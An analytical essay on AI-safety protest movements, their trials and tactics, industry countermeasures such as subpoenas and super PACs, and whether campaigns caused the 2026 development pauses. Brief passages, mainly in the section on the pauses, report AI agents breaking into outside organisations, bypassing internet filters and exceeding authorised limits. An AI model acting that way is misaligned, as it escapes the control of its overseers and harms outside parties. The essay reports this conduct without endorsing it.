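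Prosecutors charged Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught engineering at a San Francisco college for 40 years, with four misdemeanours. A jury convicted her of all four in June 2026. The judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business on First Amendment grounds, her lawyer told Gazetteer SF (*Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail but required her to serve only seven. She could work off her fines with 128 hours of community service.

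Kaufmyn is more accurately described as the first person to serve a sentence for protesting against AI. Press reports called her the first person jailed for it, but police had already held Reichstadter in December 2025 for allegedly breaking an order to stay away from OpenAI.

Stop AI got more attention from Kaufmyn's jailing than from the trial. The only journalist at the group's press conference on the morning she was due in court was from Gazetteer SF. In August, while she was in jail, *Democracy Now!* broadcast her account of why she had blocked the doors. In the program's *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, she talks about surveillance, lost jobs and suicides as well as extinction.

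The court also ordered Kaufmyn to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, though her lawyer planned to challenge the order. Such orders can keep a small group's most committed members from protesting where they most want to. By then Kaufmyn and her colleagues were shifting their attention from company executives to San Francisco's elected supervisors, whom she called "the ones that need to stop those companies".

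On 10 August 2026, student activists occupied the lobby of the building that houses OpenAI's Washington lobbying office. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that over 30 people took part and that police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry after two hours. Some carried signs reading "OpenAI bought my Senator". The organisers, QuitGPT and the climate group Sunrise Movement, wanted politicians to "Dump Big Tech". This demand was more achievable than Stop AI's, because a senator can return a donation much more easily than OpenAI can stop developing AI.

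### The necessity defence

Kaufmyn admitted blocking the door and argued necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent something worse. A defendant in California normally has to show that:

- she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm to herself or someone else;
- she had no adequate legal alternative;
- her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided;
- she believed the act was necessary, and a reasonable person would have believed so too;
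- she did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The necessity defence suits someone who breaks into a cabin to escape a blizzard. Kaufmyn would have struggled most with the requirement that she had no legal alternative, since the police had offered her one a few feet away. She could answer that lawful protest had not stopped OpenAI, but the chain had not stopped it either. The danger was also uncertain and not immediate, so a jury could believe that AI might one day kill everyone and still find that there was no emergency that Saturday.

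Kaufmyn often cited Altman's remark that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us", and her lawyers tried to use his words in her defence. They subpoenaed him to testify, but a court quashed the subpoena in December 2025. Stuart Russell did testify, and he argued for rigorous safety guarantees.

IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* reports that the jury rejected Kaufmyn's necessity argument. However, the jury may not have been allowed to consider it, because a judge can let experts testify and still withhold the defence from the jury. The Stranger (2016) reported that this happened in the trial of five climate activists who had blocked oil trains in Washington State, where the judge refused to instruct the jury on necessity and asked jurors to disregard all of the defence's expert witnesses. In either case, Kaufmyn's argument failed, and her trial gives later defendants no precedent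 to rely on.

An animal-rights case may be more useful to AI protesters. A California appeal court also rejected the necessity defense in that case, according to Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*. But it held that the defendant should have been allowed to argue that he honestly, though wrongly, believed necessity made his trespass legal. He had obtained opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor beforehand. His charges included trespass with intent to interfere with a business, one of the offences the jury convicted Kaufmyn of, so the argument could help an AI protester. However, each court that rejects necessity makes it harder for the next defendant to claim an honest belief that it applied.

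### Disruption and the radical flank

The best evidence on disruptive protest comes from other movements, and it gives campaigners reasons both to use disruption and to avoid it. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people read about protests by groups such as animal-rights activists. Readers supported a movement less if its members had blocked a highway or vandalised property than if they had protested more mildly. In five of the six experiments, they also became less sympathetic to the cause. But extreme actions also attract the most publicity.

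However, a group that loses support may still help its allies. A movement's radical flank is the part with the most extreme demands or tactics. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read the same description of a moderate group but different descriptions of another group in the same movement. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, because the moderates then seemed more reasonable. Radical demands did not have the same effect.

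Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much older and more conventional group, rose from about 50% to about 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have increased their support for Friends of the Earth. But everyone in Britain could have heard about the protest, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The United Nations also held its annual climate conference that month, which may have affected support.

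These results suggest that Stop AI could help PauseAI by chaining doors but not by demanding a permanent ban. There are several reasons to doubt that the effect would be as large for AI:

- Nearly everyone in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil. Most Americans have probably never heard of Stop AI, and a group cannot make its allies look moderate to people who don't know it exists.
- Friends of the Earth had been a familiar name for fifty years. PauseAI is also new to most people, and some will think that halting the training of advanced AI is radical enough.
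- The public has to be able to tell the groups apart. Someone who confuses Pause AI with Stop AI may blame one for what the other does.

The studies also measured public opinion rather than corporate behavior, which is what AI campaigners want to change. Three percentage points of extra support might help a group raise money or get a meeting with a legislator. On its own, it would put little pressure on a company whose customers keep using its products despite disapproving of them.

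Violence has a worse record than nonviolent protest. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. He found that nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the vote in nearby counties by 1.6 to 2.5%. He estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, who opposed much of what the protesters wanted. These findings give campaigners no reason to expect violence to help, but they concern riots and mass protests over civil rights, so they are weak evidence of how the public would react to an attack by one person.

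### Threats and an attack

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that callers had told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". Stop AI was among those who raised the alarm. Kirchner had reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence during the argument in which he allegedly hit Matthew Hall. No attack followed, but Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in July 2026. At the press conference before her trial, Kaufmyn asked him over the livestream to get in touch because his friends were worried about him.

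On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down.

The known links between Moreno-Gama and the campaign groups are slight. PauseAI said he had joined its public server on Discord, a chat platform, two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. One from December 2025 read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he had joined its online forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and posted nothing more after being told yes. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

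Most of this comes from the groups themselves, which have an interest in distancing themselves from him. Saying that someone was never a member also means less when a group has an open forum than when it has a membership list. Still, nothing in these accounts suggests that either group encouraged him, and Stop AI's reply discouraged him from even discussing violence there.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. She told Goldman that she kept having to interrupt this work to answer questions about a man she had nothing to do with. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some members were anxious about being associated with the attack.

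### Do extreme warnings invite violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, thinks the groups share responsibility even though they forbid violence. She argues that young and anxious people who keep hearing that extinction is imminent may conclude that they must do something extreme. She accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but says she raises the stakes by talking about doom. The argument applies even if only one person in an audience of ten million takes the message as a reason to attack somebody.

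People also sometimes ask campaigners why they don't do more if they mean what they say. Pho describes a gap between AI safety advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures. The question is fair when it concerns hunger strikes and blockades, but an unstable person could hear it as a dare to commit violence. People who believe in a danger can still reject tactics that would not reduce it. Killing one chief executive would not stop his company, let alone its rivals, and it would discredit everyone who had asked the companies to stop.

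The best reply to Weiss-Blatt is that people are entitled to give a true warning and ask for a lawful remedy. Doctors and climate scientists do this even though some listeners despair. Altman and Amodei have also warned of extinction, so they would share the responsibility if the warning itself were to blame. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, distinguishes groups that want regulation or a pause from those that want to destroy technology by force. He also notes that the Luddites, English textile workers who opposed machines that disrupted their lives, turned to violence after nobody listened to them. If he is right, silencing peaceful groups could make violence more likely.

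That reply defends only warnings that are true, and campaigners sometimes exaggerate. In PauseAI's press release, Russell says that most experts put the chance of extinction between 10% and 50% if companies build superintelligence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about advanced AI in general. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Those figures are alarming, but "most experts" exaggerates them. Kaufmyn told *Democracy Now!* that executives ignore the danger because they expect to be uploaded and made immortal, but she has no way of knowing that about most of them.

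A metaphor can also imply that violence is justified. David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference, said the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". He was calling for nonviolent action, but most people think it is acceptable to use force against somebody holding a gun to their head. Saying that the companies are taking an unacceptable risk, and that Congress should stop them, conveys the same danger without implying that listeners must defend themselves.

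Campaign groups can also give frightened people a peaceful way to act, as Sizemore argues. Whether these groups prevent more violence than they provoke probably depends on how well they know the people involved. Stop AI's members knew Kirchner well enough to alert the police and OpenAI, but they knew Moreno-Gama only as a newcomer who asked one worrying question and then went quiet.

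## How companies respond, and what campaigns can claim

A company under pressure from campaigners can say nothing, attack them, adopt part of their message or change its conduct. OpenAI has done all four since 2025.

### Silence

A company loses nothing by staying silent, and its silence gives reporters little to write a second article about. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not respond to the hunger strikers outside their offices in September 2025. A company can also meet its critics without giving them any information. The San Francisco Foundation, which helped lead the Californian coalition against OpenAI's restructuring, met OpenAI's representatives and asked for details of the plan. According to Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, the representatives did not answer its questions (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*).

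A company can ignore questions only from people who have no power to compel an answer. OpenAI, for example, could ignore the foundation's questions but not those of California's attorney general.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

By October 2025, OpenAI had used Elon Musk's lawsuit against it to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company: The Midas Project, Encode, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence, and the parties to a lawsuit can send one to outsiders.

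OpenAI asked about links to Musk, but Field found that it also asked for much more:

- The Midas Project had to name all its funders, with dates and amounts, and hand over its documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure.
- Encode had to produce its communications about SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, which it had helped to pass.
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly had to produce documents about two other Californian bills, one of which might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.
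- The San Francisco Foundation had to describe its relations with Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Meta, and provide everything it had on OpenAI's structure.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports his argument that Encode had joined the legal dispute by siding with Musk. The other groups had also opposed the restructuring, so he thought Musk might have been funding them too.

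Kwon's reason is fair for Encode, which had asked to file a brief supporting Musk, and for the Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter Musk had signed. It is weak for The Midas Project. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee, and its public tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 for the previous year, which would be little for a group backed by Musk. Finding out whether Musk funded a nonprofit also doesn't require its messages about a state safety law.

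The groups told NBC News that the demands looked like intimidation (*OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, 2025). Whatever OpenAI intended, answering a subpoena is expensive for a small organisation. Encode, which had three staff, found lawyers who worked for free, and its general counsel said this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston could not find an insurer willing to cover his group against legal costs. The OpenAI Files drew on his confidential conversations with former employees, who might not have spoken to him if they had expected OpenAI to read his notes.

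The blog post *OpenAI #15* accepts that subpoenas are routine in a lawsuit but objects to how much OpenAI asked for. It argues that the company could have limited the damage by blaming overzealous lawyers and apologising, much as it had backed down in 2024 over its agreements with departing staff. Kwon defended the subpoenas instead. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and said he might be risking his career by saying so.

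OpenAI got little from the court. In August, a judge said that after seeing the scope of the company's requests, the court was reconsidering how much evidence to let it seek. On 29 August, a magistrate judge blocked, for the time being, further inquiries into Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy OpenAI and any part Meta played in it, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). Johnston's lawyers told him he did not have to produce everything, and by October he had not done so.

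The subpoenas did not silence their best-known targets. Within months The Midas Project was accusing OpenAI of breaking SB 53. But groups that were never subpoenaed may have become more cautious and declined to sign letters, though nobody can count how often this happened. In 2026 The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* listed the subpoenas among nonprofit leaders' continuing worries about OpenAI. Bell pointed out that the subpoenas also did harm by drawing reporters' attention away from the restructuring.

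### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, supports light federal regulation of AI. A super PAC is an American political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. The money came from these people and other investors, not from OpenAI, although campaigners often describe it as OpenAI's fund.

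The fund copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge reserve of money, punishing candidates who favour regulation and rewarding friendly ones in both parties. The method applies the campaigners' own logic to legislators. A politician who expects millions of dollars in hostile advertising may drop a bill before the fund has spent anything.

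Leading the Future made an example of Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, who was running for Congress in a Democratic primary. Public First, a rival network that favours stricter regulation, supported him. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on his race, 42% of their total spending on the primaries. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives $8 million against Bores and $15 million for him. He lost in June, although his side had spent nearly twice as much.

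### What the money bought

Both networks claimed success after the November elections. NDTV Profit's figures allow a rough comparison:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Spending per candidate | $1.1 million | $3.7 million |

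Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when NDTV Profit published these figures. The last row is total spending divided by the number of candidates, so it includes money spent on attacking opponents.

Leading the Future's win rate is a poor measure of its influence, because it gave to many candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows the same problem with Fairshake, which won 91% of its races overall but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (56%). Its candidate was the favourite in the other 74, and it won them all. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

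The largest of those bets was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future's Republican arm and Building the Future, a closely linked fund, together spent $4.8 million on her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. She lost in a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Public First's co-founder, Brad Carson, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

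Graham's defeat is weaker evidence against AI money than it looks, because Democrats did well almost everywhere and won control of Congress. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) mentions strong national headwinds for Republicans as well as anger at technology companies. Several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost.

AI mattered to voters. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping to decide important races. In an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites another poll result, in which 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their vote. Campaigners can claim some credit for this, but people living near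 data centres did not need a campaign to notice the noise or their rising electricity bills.

The money also did not reliably buy support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the fund's donors oppose. The fund's best argument is that it can win by blocking legislation. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as its spokesman pointed out, so 41 senators can stop a federal AI law even if most voters want one.

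### Anthropic's money and the pledge

Campaigners who want regulation also have allies funded by an AI company. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit linked to it, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Even so, a gift that pays for a group's other work can free other donors' money for election advertisements. NDTV Profit describes both of the largest funds, including Public First, as unabashed promoters of AI, so a voter who wants development frozen could find that neither is on their side.

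The smaller Guardrails Alliance, which is more critical of the industry, spent over $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in California whom Leading the Future had endorsed. He lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, who had signed a pledge to reject Leading the Future.

The organisers of the QuitGPT boycott wrote that pledge. Their website, *Bleeding The Future*, says that more than 50 groups support the pledge, including Indivisible and the Sunrise Movement, and lists Senator Ed Markey among the politicians who have signed. Candidates cannot return a super PAC's money, because the super PAC spends it on its own advertisements. Those who sign are therefore publicly disowning its help. The pledge works by stigmatising the super PAC, as PAX's lists stigmatised banks that invested in cluster munitions.

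There are some signs that Leading the Future has become embarrassing. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in mid-October and said he would not give again. Campaigners can't credit the pledge with much of this, because Leading the Future's part in defeating Bores had already angered many people. QuitGPT justifies its choice of target by calling Leading the Future the largest AI super PAC. Donors had promised it the most money, $140 million, but Public First says it outspent Leading the Future, and the pledge does not include refusing help from Public First.

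The website also repeats allegations that Leading the Future used covert publicity. The fund allegedly ran a fake activist account called "Jonathan Doomer" that called for violence, funded a news site that presented AI as human reporters, and paid TikTok influencers to spread fear of China. The Midas Project linked the fake account to Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with the fund. Build American AI replied that such accounts were not a core part of its strategy, which falls short of a denial. If the allegation about the account is true, the fund was fabricating evidence to support the charge that campaigners encourage violence.

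### Paying for the other side's coalition

A company absorbs a campaign when it adopts the campaign's language, funds its organisations or helps write its demands. OpenAI did this with child safety.

In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on chatbots and children that Common Sense Media had sponsored. The group's founder, Jim Steyer, then filed a ballot initiative to restore the bill's protections, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. In January 2026 the two sides agreed on a joint version. Other advocacy groups objected that it would shield AI companies from liability and weaken age checks. Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the initiative on hold in February and turned to the legislature.

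The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition formed to support that effort. OpenAI promised the coalition $10 million and was its only funder as of April. When the coalition asked child-safety organisations to endorse its priorities, some said they had not known how deeply OpenAI was involved, and at least two withdrew.

Common Sense Media had a reasonable case for negotiating with OpenAI. The threat of a popular vote gave the organization leverage, and a compromise that the industry accepted was less likely to meet another veto. But a company that funds a coalition can influence what the coalition leaves out, and OpenAI has the most to lose on liability. The groups that withdrew could not weigh that risk until they knew who was funding the coalition.

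### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 is a more important case because it concerns the speed of development. It sets out three steps, which are outside evaluators, common standards and coordination between governments. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

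Amodei may have changed his mind. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause because competitors might not. Then the attack on Hugging Face showed what badly supervised agents could do, and Anthropic admitted that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. If Amodei had only wanted favourable coverage, he could have stopped at the essay, but by December Anthropic had also delayed a model, at a cost he acknowledged, and he had outlined a law that would bind his own company.

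Alternatively, Amodei may have been taking control of the agenda. Protesters had asked for a pause, and he proposed pacing development instead, which could mean almost any speed. Developers can choose which evaluators to invite in, and can agree on common standards that they already meet. The essay appeared two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when a reputation for responsibility was especially valuable. In November he rejected a pause outright. Politicians who want to look concerned can now support his plan, which makes anyone asking for more seem unreasonable.

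These readings are compatible, since someone can become more worried and still want to be the person who decides what to do about it. Adopting the critics' language can also hurt a company, as when New York City's comptroller used Amodei's argument against Anthropic's share offering. The policy framework Anthropic has promised by 15 January 2027 should reveal more than the essays do. If it lets someone outside the company order a slowdown, the first reading will look much stronger.

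### A test for credit

Campaigners naturally claim a victory when a company does something they wanted. They deserve full credit for a concession if it passes four tests:

1. They made the demand before the company acted.
2. The change matches what they asked for.
3. The company, or people inside it, say that the demand influenced them.
4. No other cause is enough to explain the change.

This is a strict standard. INFACT's boycott of General Electric fails the last test because the end of the Cold War could explain the sale by itself. The boycott may still have hastened the sale, so a campaign that fails the test may still have had some influence.

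Brockman's political spending comes closer to passing. He had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million. After the fund helped to defeat Bores, many OpenAI employees objected, and in September he dropped the second gift. The employees' complaints came before his decision, and reports of it cite them. No other cause is obvious, though the fund's growing unpopularity may have made the decision easier. His decision only partly matches the complaints, because the fund kept the first $25 million. Most of the credit belongs to OpenAI's staff, although QuitGPT had been attacking Brockman's donations since February.

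### The pauses of 2026

Campaigners had asked for a pause since 2023, and in 2026 several developers stopped or delayed some of their work:

| Date | What the company did | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had broken into outside organisations |
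| September | OpenAI paused other training, and tool use by its most capable models | Agents had got around restrictions on internet access |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
| 30 November | Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models and delayed its next training run | No particular safety problem |

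The details of the OpenAI cases come from the company's statements and from reports by Axios, the Associated Press and Reuters. The Associated Press linked the September training pause to agents that had probed American government websites, while the Press Trust of India said an agent that bypassed an internet filter had triggered it.

All five changes pass the timing test, because the demand for a pause was already three years old. The four from August and September fail the last test, because a company whose agents have attacked outsiders has good reasons to stop and repair its safeguards even without protests, including lawsuits and the fear of another attack.

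These four changes also match the demands only loosely. Trazzi wants every major developer to stop together, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped certain activities for their own reasons. The September training pause was closest to what PauseAI asks for, since OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. But OpenAI decides when it is confident, and PauseAI wants that decision under democratic control. In August, OpenAI had restarted its largest planned training run within ten days of announcing a hold.

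Anthropic's November delay is the campaigners' best candidate for a decision they influenced, because no single incident explains it. The 14-day wait that came with it is also a small step towards what the "Stop RSI" protesters had demanded eleven days earlier. But campaigners can't claim much credit, because Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September, and his own staff, the summer's break-ins and the prospect of regulation all pushed him the same way. To pass the third test, campaigners would need someone at Anthropic to say that the protests came up when the company made the decision.

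Campaigners may have had an indirect effect that this test misses. A company that has a security failure is more likely to stop work if journalists, legislators and its own employees already think that stopping is a sensible response. Years of letters and marches may have helped persuade them. This is plausible but nearly impossible to check, because there was no similar attack in a year without campaigns.

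Michaël Trazzi believes that chief executives have begun to listen. Altman and Amodei both said in September 2026 that the industry should pace itself, and Demis Hassabis has spoken favourably of a collective pause. But Trazzi, as an organiser, has an incentive to be optimistic, and Amodei has considered the campaigners' arguments and explained why he disagrees with them.

### How far protest caused earlier restrictions

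Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has taken part in AI protests, tried in 2023 to put numbers on what protest had achieved against other technologies. He defined protest broadly, to include open letters and public advocacy, and gave a range for each case:

| Restriction | Effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Specific emissions cuts in British climate policy, 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on dimming sunlight | 30 to 60 |
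| Europe's effective halt to approving new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30 to 50 |
| Ronald Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20 to 40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a similar British experiment | 10 to 30 |
| Germany's closure of its nuclear power stations, 2011 to 2023 | 10 to 30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5 to 25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5 to 15 |
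| Arms treaties that followed Reagan's move | 5 to 15 |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons programme, 1960s | 1 to 15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1 to 10 |

Each figure is the chance of the restriction with protests minus the chance without them. For example, if a government had a 20% chance of banning a technology without protests and a 50% chance with them, the protests added 30 percentage points. Harrison first subtracted the chance without protests from 100%, because the restriction had in fact happened. That would give 80 points in this example. A reader pointed out that this was a mistake, because an event can happen without having been certain, and Harrison revised his account.

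Nobody can observe either probability, so the results are judgments. Harrison spent only a few hours reading about each case and looked for clues such as timing and rival explanations. With SCoPEx, the researchers' advisory committee halted a test flight about a month after Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, an Indigenous organisation, demanded its cancellation. With SPICE, some of the engineers had applied for a related patent, and the lead scientist gave that conflict of interest as the reason for cancelling. Harrison therefore gave protesters about half as much credit for SPICE as for SCoPEx.

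The estimates are more useful for comparing cases than as exact figures. They tend to be higher where one institution could decide alone and lower where governments had to agree on a treaty. This is discouraging for AI campaigners, most of whom want an international agreement. All the cases ended in some kind of restriction, so they cannot show how often protests fail.

### Do these cases teach the right lessons?

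One critic replied to Harrison that none of these movements had faced companies able and willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that governments thought so important to national competitiveness. Harrison answered that oil companies and the makers of genetically modified crops had also lobbied heavily, and that an earlier German decision to keep nuclear plants open was worth about €73 billion to their owners. Nuclear weapons were also important to national security, yet Sweden gave up its programme.

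His answer was stronger in 2023 than it is now. He estimated then that Anthropic was worth about $5 billion, and argued that AI laboratories had far fewer resources than the oil companies. During Anthropic's first two weeks on the stock market, its value stayed near or above $1.3 trillion, about 260 times his estimate. He thought protest had one of its largest effects on SCoPEx, but that was a university project that could stop with little loss.

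The critic also worried that a campaign could succeed without reducing the underlying danger, because politicians who respond to public anger may deal only with whatever caused it. Opponents of genetically modified crops and nuclear power won partly by frightening the public, and many scientists think they frightened people about the wrong things. The critic thought campaigners should direct politicians to researchers who can explain the risk, as happened with CFCs, where scientific evidence of damage to the ozone layer guided the rules.

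Harrison pointed out that the scientists who wanted CFC rules had benefited from public pressure too, and the two approaches can work together. But the 2026 elections partly support the critic's worry. The 43 cities that voted to restrict data centres may get less noise and lower electricity bills, while the developers train the same models elsewhere.
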